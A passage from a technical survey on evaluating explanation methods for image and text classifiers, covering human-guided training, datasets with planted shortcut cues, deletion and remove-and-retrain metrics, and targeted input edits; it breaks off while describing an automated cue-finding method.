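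The results on the crosses also provide some support for guidance. The shortcut in those images was a box in a corner, and trained networks with better heatmaps tended to make better predictions. This relationship disappeared in the X-rays, where differences between hospitals and views affect much of the image. The X-ray datasets were fairly small and the reversal was extreme, so the researchers do not rule out a relationship in other settings.

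### When random regions help as much

Better predictions after guidance don't prove that the model learned from the marked regions. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Their dataset, VQA-CPv2, has different common answers to each type of question in training and test, so a model that has learned to guess from the question's wording does badly on the test.

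Two guidance methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by eight to ten points. Both train the model to be more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions.

| Regions used for guidance | HINT: training accuracy | HINT: test accuracy | SCR: training accuracy | SCR: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
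| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Training accuracy fell in every case, which suggests that guidance helped by making the model rely less on the usual answers to each type of question. To test this, the researchers dropped the regions and added a loss that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to only 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

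Training with the relevant regions did improve the explanations. As measured by gradients, these models based correct answers on a relevant region more often than the other versions did. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that experiments of this kind underestimate how much guidance helps. Many questions concern something missing from the model's representation of the image, so no training could teach the model to look at it. The labels are also noisy. In one large dataset, 5.4 objects per question counted as relevant based on their position, but only 2.6 also matched the question's content. These faults could hide a benefit from correct regions, but they don't explain why random regions raised accuracy by eight points.

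*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) uses a more direct test. It runs the model again with only the relevant objects, then with only the irrelevant ones. An answer passes if it stays the same in the first case and changes in the second. Random guidance could raise a model's accuracy without helping it pass.

### When guidance changed the answers

Ying and colleagues also tested their combination of the four objectives with random regions, and this time the correct regions mattered. On computer-drawn scenes with shifted answers, their method scored 43.8% with the correct regions and 33.3% with random ones, compared with 39.1% for the best training without human regions. On a set of photographs, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 34.9%. For a stronger model that had already trained on many images and captions, the gain on the drawn scenes was only about one point.

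Alignment alone raised accuracy on the drawn scenes from 36.8% to 41.6%, slightly more than training on the relevant objects alone (40.9%). This conflicts with Dembinsky and colleagues' results, where penalizing heatmaps helped much less than masking, possibly because Ying and colleagues' models received a list of detected objects instead of pixels. Ying and colleagues' test also changed the usual answers to questions, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues' changed a visual shortcut.

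The full method gave the best accuracy but made the explanations less plausible. The rank correlation between the model's and people's importance scores fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Across four million predictions, plausibility was a sign of a correct answer only when the explanation was also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 12.5% of the time when the explanation was least plausible and about 90% of the time when it was most plausible. Among the least faithful, accuracy hardly varied with plausibility. Ying and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation.

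They also found that adding results from masked-input tests to ordinary accuracy did not improve predictions of how well a model would do on shifted questions. These tests do show how a model behaves when objects are missing.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested guidance on photographs in which every landbird in the training set appeared on land and every waterbird on water. They drew boxes around the birds in only 1% of the training images and rewarded the network for keeping positive attributions inside the boxes. Accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained networks to name the background, using the region outside the boxes as the evidence, and accuracy on the same group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. Guidance therefore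 improved accuracy on both tasks with the same photographs, which would be hard to explain if it merely made the network forget its training data.

These were B-cos networks, whose explanations come from the same weighted sums that produce the answer. This may make it harder for the explanation to change without the network changing too. On ordinary photographs, when the test images were of the same kind as the training images, improving the heatmaps usually reduced accuracy somewhat, because objects still appeared with their usual surroundings in the test images.

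Tao and Shokri trained for the two goals in alternating steps instead of adding them in one loss. One step is ordinary classification, and the other makes the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the marked region alone. They trained networks to tell drawn foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones. To check whether the networks had learned to use head shape, they tested them on the triangles and circles alone. After 100 training images, ordinary networks scored 62%, networks with Ross and colleagues' penalty 61%, and networks trained in alternating steps 81%.

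### Penalizing the gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues kept the gradient penalty but removed the loophole in the tag example. Their method looks for the largest gradient that occurs when the unmarked pixels vary:

penalty = λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

Here m is 1 for unmarked pixels and 0 for marked ones, ξ is a change to the image, and ε limits its size. If ε is a little over 1, the search can lower the tag's brightness from 2 to 1, where the score is no longer flat, so the penalty is above zero. If the gradient stays below some value δ throughout the search range, changing the unmarked pixels within that range can alter the score by at most δ × ε, which a small gradient at the original image alone does not guarantee.

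Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so the researchers tried three approximations. One samples random changes, another searches step by step for a bad case, and the third calculates an upper limit. The table gives each method's percent accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| Training | Digits with grey squares | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
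| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Best of the three approximations | 94.7 | 78.2 | 82.3 |

The upper limit was the best approximation for digits and plants, and random sampling was the best for skin lesions. The original penalty also helped the worst group in all three datasets, a better result than Viviano and colleagues found on X-rays. But its results on plants varied widely between runs, and it lowered average accuracy on skin lesions from 82.0% to 72.5%.

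All these methods need marks that separate the shortcut from the evidence, and no outline can do that for a tint or a grey cube. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that imprecise outlines from automatic segmentation could lower a model's performance. Coarse marks can still work if the penalty allows for them. When Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by up to 50%, the heatmaps stayed nearly as good if training rewarded only the share of attribution inside the box, but became markedly worse if it rewarded the network for filling the whole box.

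## Datasets in which the true cue is known

A heatmap over a mug is wrong if the classifier used the price tag, but with ordinary photographs, nobody knows which cue it used. Researchers therefore build controlled datasets in which they choose the cue that predicts the label. They then train a model that needs that cue and check whether the explanation marks it.

### The procedure

For the mugs and bowls, the procedure would have seven steps:

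1. Choose a cue, such as a price tag in the corner.
2. Insert it so that it predicts the label, by pasting a tag on every photograph labelled "mug" and on none labelled "bowl".
3. Remove or weaken the other evidence. The simplest way is to toss a coin for each label before pasting the tags, so that about half the photographs labelled "mug" show bowls.
4. Train a classifier.
5. Prove that it uses the tag.
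6. Compute attributions for new photographs.
7. Score each attribution by how much of it falls on the tag.

Without the third step, the classifier might recognize mugs by their handles and ignore the tags. A heatmap over the handle would then be correct, but the score would count it as a failure. Zhou and colleagues, who made the altered bird photographs, found this fault in a dataset of dogs and birds that Adebayo and others published in 2020. The background predicted the animal perfectly, and Adebayo and others treated it as the only correct thing to highlight. But a model trained on those images was accurate when shown either the background alone or the animal alone.

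### Proving that the model uses the cue

Suppose the researchers keep each original label with probability r and swap it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the tags can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With a coin toss, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. A classifier that scores clearly above the limit on new photographs must be using the tags. The smaller the test set, the further above the limit the score has to be, because guessing gets at least 15 of 20 photographs right about 2% of the time, but at least 150 of 200 right less than once in a billion attempts.

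Altered test sets can also show that a classifier relies on the tag. Such a classifier should stay accurate when the tags contradict the objects and fall to chance when the tags are random. Researchers also need a control classifier trained without tags. If the control does better than chance on the tagged test set, the labels can be predicted from something other than the tag.

A fall in accuracy proves only that the model relied on the cue to some extent. Clark and colleagues' networks still scored 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, so a correct heatmap would have to mark both the watermark and the animal, in unknown proportions. Accuracy is also an average, so even very high accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the cue in every image.

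The researchers must also decide where the attribution should fall. If images of mugs have a tag in the corner and images of bowls do not, the classifier can answer "bowl" because the corner is empty, and a heatmap that marks the empty corner is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere an inserted cue could have appeared, whatever the image's label. They point out that earlier tests often accepted only the cue for the class in question and may have rejected correct heatmaps.

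### Altered photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species from Flickr and trained ResNet-34 networks to separate pairs that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They assigned the labels at random, then altered every photograph with a positive label by blurring part of it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Seventy of the 100 networks scored above 95%, which they could do only by using the alteration.

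The share of attribution inside the altered region should have been close to 100%, however large the region was. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a flat heatmap would have scored about 40%. No method was reliable for all five alterations.

The methods often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the answer. LIME can hide a watermark to see how the answer changes, but it cannot add a missing one. A method that works well on positive answers could therefore produce a misleading heatmap for a negative one.

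Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. Since the labels were random, a network could improve only by relying more on the alteration, so the share of attribution given to the alteration should have risen with the network's accuracy. This happened consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also marked large watermarks better than small ones, which is a drawback because people need the most help with cues they can't easily see.

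When the labels are only partly random, the bird itself is also evidence, and there is no single correct division of the credit. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value, the rule on which SHAP is based, to set a minimum for the altered region. Suppose r is 0.8 and the network is always right. The region alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. If the bird is already available, the region raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%, a gain of at least 20 points. The average is 35 points out of a total of 50, so the region should get at least 70% of the credit. In general, the minimum for a perfect network is

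1.5 − r

SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as one would expect from this rule, but its attribution to the other alterations did not fall. This may be partly because SHAP divides the class score for a single image, while this minimum concerns accuracy over many images.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before any real analysis by training a model that has to use a known cue and checking whether the method finds it.

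### When several objects decide the answer

In the bird photographs, the answer depends on only one region. Kim and colleagues made their images of letters and boxes to test more complicated rules. Each image is 64 pixels square and may contain a letter, a large box and a small box, in white on black. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image.

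The researchers labelled each kind of image according to a rule, trained a network, and tested it on new images of each kind separately. Some kinds differ by only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects change the answer. The researchers used two simple rules, one based on the letter and one on the large box, and five complex rules. One complex rule gives a positive answer only if both boxes are present. Another depends on the letter when the small box is present and on the large box when the small box is absent.

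Kim and colleagues measured the shares of attribution that fell on relevant and irrelevant objects. They counted a method as successful if the share on relevant objects exceeded 0.5. With the simple rules, only the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation failed to meet this threshold on average. Scores fell as the number of irrelevant objects in the images increased, even though the network still followed the same rule.

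With the complex rules, even the better methods, such as integrated gradients and LRP, barely reached 0.5 on average. Grad-CAM fell further. Only a variant of LRP succeeded on every relevant kind of image for any complex rule, and it did so for just one of the five. The pattern was similar in two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so its heatmaps would give a user little indication of which rule a network followed. In one image, the heatmap made the large box seem most important, although the network used only the letter.

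A test in which a single region decides the answer cannot expose this failure. Part of the difficulty is that even a perfect heatmap cannot express a rule like "use the letter if the small box is present". The evaluation, however, required only that more than half of the attribution fall on the relevant objects.

### Images with cells that cannot affect the answer

Researchers can also change the network so that part of the image cannot affect the output, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with the bottom strip. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, joined four ImageNet photographs into a 2 × 2 grid. They used VGG11 and ResNet18, with only photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence.

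In an older version of this test, the network processes the whole grid, and a heatmap for one class should stay inside the cell that shows that class. But if two cells show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed. A heatmap that marks both dogs would then lose points even though it is faithful.

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by processing each cell separately and giving each its own final classification step. The other three cells could no longer influence the answer, so any attribution there had to be wrong. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. Because of its averaging step, Grad-CAM marked both photographs, although only one affected the answer. Layer-CAM, which has no such step, avoided the mistake.

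The gradient, guided backpropagation, input × gradient and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on the separated cells, because a pixel that cannot affect the score has a gradient of zero. On the connected grid, when applied to the input pixels, they placed positive attribution outside the correct cell nearly as readily as inside it. Guided backpropagation's good result calls for caution, since a partial copy of the image also passes if it stays within the correct cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show which pixels inside that cell are correct.

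The researchers also found that some comparisons between methods had been unfair. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last stage of a network, while integrated gradients and input × gradient explain all of it. When they applied all three at the last convolutional layer, the methods did about equally well on the connected grid.

### Drawn scenes and imaginary birds

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions about computer-drawn scenes to determine which object should matter. Each scene contains three to ten objects, and a typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network tested in the paper answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. For six of the ten methods compared, the table shows the average share of attribution on the object the question asks about and on all objects together.

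| Method | On the right object | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Input × gradient | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

In this network, guided backpropagation did more than trace outlines, because most of its attribution to objects fell on the right one instead of spreading over all of them. This result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' tests, where guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM did well, although Arras and colleagues present it as a contradiction. A trained network can filter out irrelevant objects, as with Yona and Greenfeld's digits and shapes.

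The scores also depended on each method's settings. Arras and colleagues tuned these on the same questions, using the correct regions as a guide, so an ordinary user without those regions could not tune them as well. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with the average colour as the baseline but 0.27 with black.

CLEVR-XAI does not strictly prove that the network used the object. The network might, for example, have recognized a shape from its shadow, which lies outside the marked region. Arras and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods changed by at most 0.02, so shadows probably don't explain the results.

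Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tested in *FunnyBirds* whether explanations rank the parts of an object correctly. They drew 50 imaginary species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They then removed one part at a time and recorded how far the class score fell. Some birds in the training set also lacked parts, so such images were not new to the networks.

If ρ is the rank correlation between these falls and the attributions, averaged over the test images, the score is

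½ + ½ρ

Suppose the beak matters most, followed by the tail, wings, eyes and feet. An explanation that swaps only the beak and the tail has a ρ of 0.9 and scores 0.95, while random rankings average 0.5. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that none of the methods ranked the parts reliably, though they tended to find the important ones. How the methods compared with each other also changed from one network to another.

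Removing parts one at a time can also miss important parts. If the beak and the tail can each identify the species, removing either one changes the model's output little, so both look unimportant.

The same images exposed a different fault in ProtoPNet. This network explains its answer by pairing part of the image with a similar-looking part of a training image. Only 510 of 1,000 such pairs showed the same part of the bird in both images, and 26% of the patches from the test images touched no part.

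### Planted words

Wiegreffe and Pinter's dispute with Jain and Wallace over attention was hard to settle because nobody knew which words their classifiers used. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their classifier scored over 97%, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

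In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. One trained model concentrated its attention on exactly those articles, but the result did not hold up when the researchers repeated the training ten times. As in the "dull film" example, a neighbouring word with a high weight may have carried information from an article, but a person looking for the cue would still have missed it.

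Models that select words and then predict from them did much better. Nearly all of them selected articles almost as well as possible when every article mattered. When only half of the articles mattered, the models also selected ones unrelated to the label, especially when trained by reinforcement learning, so a user could not have told from the highlights which half was relevant.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real task in the training data, because a developer's model normally has to learn genuine evidence as well as any shortcut. Their protocol has six steps:

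1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, plant the shortcut in them and set their labels by it. Add these to the original data, and make a separate test set in which every text has the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the original data and another on the mixed data, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Verify on the planted test set that the second model uses the shortcut.
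5. Rank the words of each text with every explanation method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted words.

The datasets contain three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single planted word determines the label. In the second, the word determines the label only if another planted word is also present. In the third, the order of two planted words determines the label, and neither word predicts it alone.

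The researchers applied each type to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. On the planted test sets, the models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts gave the labels away. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the usual test would not have revealed the shortcut.

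### Scoring a planted-word test

If the shortcut has k words, precision at k is the fraction of them among the k highest-ranked words:

precision at k = (planted words in the top k) / k

A second score, the rank, is how far down the list a user has to read to find all the planted words.

Suppose the planted words are "wug" and "dax", and a text is positive when "wug" comes first. The text "a wug warm and funny dax film" is therefore positive, and k is 2. Three methods rank its words as follows:

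| Position | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wug | funny | warm |
| 2 | funny | wug | funny |
| 3 | dax | warm | film |
| 4 | warm | film | wug |
| 5 | film | dax | dax |
| **Precision at 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Rank** | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Methods A and B have the same precision, but a user of method B has to read further to find both words. Method C has the lowest precision but the most plausible explanation, since a person would probably mark "warm" and "funny".

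### How the rankings changed

Bastings and colleagues compared many versions of four kinds of method. The table gives precision on IMDB, the dataset with the longer film reviews. "Gradient length" combines the gradients for all the numbers that represent a word into one positive score. The integrated gradients versions use a placeholder word as the baseline.

| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
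|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, input × gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A developer who tested the LSTM only with single words would conclude that all four methods were perfect, but with a word in context, input × gradient found only about a third of the planted words. On BERT, gradient length was the best of these methods for both two-word shortcuts and tied for best for single words, but on the LSTM it was the worst for ordered pairs.

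Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of each word's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, lets positive and negative values cancel. For BERT and ordered pairs on IMDB, averaging lowered precision from 0.96 to 0.41. For single words, changing the baseline of integrated gradients from BERT's mask symbol to its padding symbol lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.28.

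Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The test can show whether a method misses a planted word or ranks it far down. But a method can mark all the planted words correctly without the user learning the rule. For example, highlighting both "wug" and "dax" doesn't show that their order determined the answer.

### Sentences that differ only in gender

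Planted symbols look nothing like ordinary language. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses natural words instead. It contains female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A classifier must identify which version it is given. In a harder dataset, only the words that refer to the subject change, so "Aunt" stays the same.

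Each sentence occurs once with every label, so the unchanged words do not predict the label. A classifier that ignored the altered words would be right a third of the time on average. After training, BERT scored 98.7% to 99.8% on the first dataset, depending on which of its layers the researchers trained, and 90.2% to 98.8% on the harder one.

Wilming and colleagues measured what share of each method's attribution fell on the altered words. A method can get a perfect score by highlighting "she" but not "her", because the classifier may have needed only one of them. Integrated gradients did best for all versions of BERT. But on the harder dataset, most methods placed less than a quarter of their attribution on the altered words. No method did better than a baseline that ignores the model and scores each word by its correlation with the label.

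Scores were higher when the researchers retrained BERT's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the model processes the sentence. They were higher still for a small attention model trained only on these sentences. Wilming and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT's original training left it with gender associations that affect the explanations. For example, if BERT links "kitchen" with women, it may respond slightly to that word even when the pronouns determine the answer.

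The benchmark counts highlighting "kitchen" as an error because the word does not predict the label in these sentences, but a faithful explanation should highlight it if it changed BERT's score. The benchmark therefore cannot separate errors in the explanation method from faithful explanations of what BERT used. BERT's high accuracy proves that it used the altered words, but it could also have used other words. Other datasets test the same definition of a correct explanation on a harder case by including suppressors, which help a model without predicting the label themselves.

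### From planted cues to natural ones

A planted cue usually predicts the label perfectly, and the researchers have removed most of the competing evidence. Natural shortcuts are less consistent and compete with more evidence. For example, only about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, and a classifier could also learn something from the horses.

Experiments differ on how much realism matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the scores fell, and in the worst cases every method scored far below 0.5 even for the simple rules. Kim and colleagues therefore treat results on plain images as a rough upper limit for more realistic ones. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured body parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. The results may differ because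 the two groups used different methods and networks, or because the relevant objects were easier to separate from the background in one dataset than in the other.

Some recent benchmarks vary how strongly a model depends on the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of ten points, and trains a separate classifier at each level. As the block becomes more common, the classifiers rely on it more and on the rest of the image less, so the attributions to the rest of the image should fall too. The benchmark measures this by correlation, which ignores the size of the change. If true reliance on the rest of the image fell steadily from 100% to 0% across the classifiers while the attribution fell steadily from 100% to 99%, the correlation would still be perfect.

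*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses a dataset of actions photographed in their typical surroundings, such as climbing on a rock wall. Its method names the parts of each image and averages the attribution for each name over many images. The paper compares a network trained on these photographs with one that had also seen the actions in unusual places. The second network's heatmaps gave more importance to the person and generally less to rock, water and sea. This is the expected direction, but the dataset does not show how much either network used the background in any one photograph. Dembinsky and colleagues leave tests on natural shortcuts to future work.

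The most direct comparison comes from Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They used gradient length with BERT, the combination that had done best in Bastings and colleagues' tests. For each text, they kept the five highest-scoring words, then grouped texts whose kept words were similar. They first planted a rule that depended on two words. One group contained all 227 texts with the planted rule and no others.

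They then looked for a natural shortcut in IMDB, where at least 12% of the reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10". Earlier research had shown that models like BERT use these ratings to predict whether a review is positive. Among 2,500 reviews that the model had classified as negative, 245 contained a rating. In the best group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, but the group included only half of the 245.

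Ebert and colleagues also grouped the texts by BERT's internal summary of each one, without any explanation method. This also worked perfectly for the planted rule, but its precision for the ratings was only 0.12. The planted test therefore failed to distinguish a useful approach from one that was nearly useless on the natural shortcut.

In most of the reviews where the successful approach missed the rating, no more than one of the five highest-scoring words was a digit. Gradient length may have scored the ratings too low, or BERT may have relied on words such as "terrible" in those reviews and made little use of the rating. Researchers cannot tell from this dataset which explanation is right, because nobody planted the ratings or removed the other evidence. To find out, they would have to change the rating in each review and see whether the model's answer changed.

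## Testing a model by changing its input

Researchers can change the input and run the model again even when nobody has planted a cue. They can delete the parts of the input that an explanation highlights to test the explanation, or change one suspected cue, such as the rating in a film review, to test the model directly.

### Deleting what the explanation marks

*RISE* (2018) introduced two such tests for heatmaps. In deletion, software removes pixels from the image in order of importance and records the class probability f as it goes. In insertion, it starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order. Let x₋α be the image without its top-ranked fraction α of pixels, and x₊α an image with only that fraction. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

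deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x₋α) dα

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(x₊α) dα

A good heatmap has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Suppose a classifier that reads only the price tag gives "mug" a probability of 0.9 with the tag and 0.1 without it, and the tag covers 4% of the image. If the heatmap ranks the tag first, the deletion area is about 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.13. If it ranks the mug first and the tag disappears only after 30% of the pixels are deleted, the area is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The heatmap that highlights the mug looks plausible but gets the worse score, even if the person running the test doesn't know about the tag.

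For text, DeYoung and colleagues use two differences. If r is the set of highlighted words and x∖r is the rest of the text, then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

Sufficiency should be close to zero and comprehensiveness should be large. Suppose the software highlights "a warm and funny film" in a review. The model's probability for "positive" is 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the highlighted words alone and 0.80 with them removed. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which looks good, but comprehensiveness is only 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the rest of the text is nearly enough by itself for the model to predict "positive".

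The text outside the highlighted phrase may contain more praise, or it may end with the tag "staff pick". The two scores do not distinguish these cases. Deleting only the tag might not distinguish them either, because the highlighted phrase could keep the probability high, so someone would have to delete both. If the probability then fell from 0.80 to 0.50, the tag would account for much of what remained.

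### Why these scores can mislead

Two cues hide each other in this way whenever either one is enough, as with the beak and tail of the imaginary birds. A second problem is that a text or image with parts missing is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on similarly altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there. The first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar, and a deletion curve can fall for the same reason.

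The result can also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. If a classifier recognizes a mug by its black handle, filling the handle with black changes nothing, so a correct heatmap scores badly. Filling it with white would remove the handle. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion over insertion because insertion starts from a black image, which is unlike any real photograph. It also reports that sharper heatmaps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones do better on insertion, so the choice of test can determine which method scores best.

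Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow a check for this kind of inconsistency from psychological testing. They treat each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and measure agreement by

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

If α is 1, the methods rank in the same order on every image. If it is near 0, the method that ranks best on average may well do worse than another on the next image. A score can be consistently wrong, so agreement does not prove that it measures faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues also avoid blanking out pixels by using mosaics of four training photographs, much like the grids Rao and colleagues used.

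### Removing the pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, between 10% and 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
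4. Repeat this with several random starts and several shares of removed pixels.

A heatmap is better if removing the pixels it marks as important lowers the model's accuracy more. On three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the gradients for many noisy copies of the image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

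Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with a positive label if z > 0

Only the first four features contain the signal z, while all 16 contain the noise η. The 12 features without signal were removed first, which should be the worst possible order. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features started being removed.

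They took this as evidence for retraining, but the original model probably did use those 12 features. A linear model can estimate η from them and subtract it from the other four, so they are suppressors. At least part of the fall without retraining therefore correctly reflected the original model's use of those features.

The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. The difference matters a great deal when a network relies on a shortcut. Suppose a network recognizes mugs by their price tags, and a faithful heatmap marks the tags. ROAR removes the tags and trains a new network, which learns to recognize mugs by their handles. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

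*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a heatmap outlines the mug, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a mug-shaped hole, which the network can use to recognize the mug.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that ROAR favours blurry heatmaps. They compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which used the network. The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining.

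| Share of image removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is a far better explanation than the random pixels. Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults.

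Some of this improvement may reflect better heatmaps, because blurring can remove random noise, but noise removal cannot explain the result for the rectangles. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing the heatmaps from its own method brought their ROAR results level with those of two methods that produce smoother heatmaps.

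### Changing one suspected cue

A targeted change removes a suspected cue and keeps the task evidence, or removes the evidence and keeps the cue. Both changes are worth making. The invented probabilities below are for the answer "mug".

| Photograph | Classifier that needs the tag | Classifier that accepts either the tag or the mug's shape |
|---|---|---|
| Mug with tag | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mug without tag | 0.10 | 0.95 |
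| Bowl with tag | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bowl without tag | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Removing the tag from the mug shows only that the first classifier relies on it, but adding the tag to the bowl shows that both do. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both kinds of change with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Other tests of this kind replace a model's crops, withhold its image, plant words in an uncited passage or show a network only the foreground object.

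The edit must leave the correct answer unchanged and should not introduce a new cue. If someone paints over the tag, the painted patch may also affect the classifier. Painting over an equally large piece of the table instead gives a comparison.

### Finding the suspects automatically

These tests require someone to suspect the right cue. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava automated this step for text classifiers. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, their procedure had five steps:

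1. GPT-4o read batches of sentence pairs without labels and proposed 625 surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by testing whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "not" or "never".
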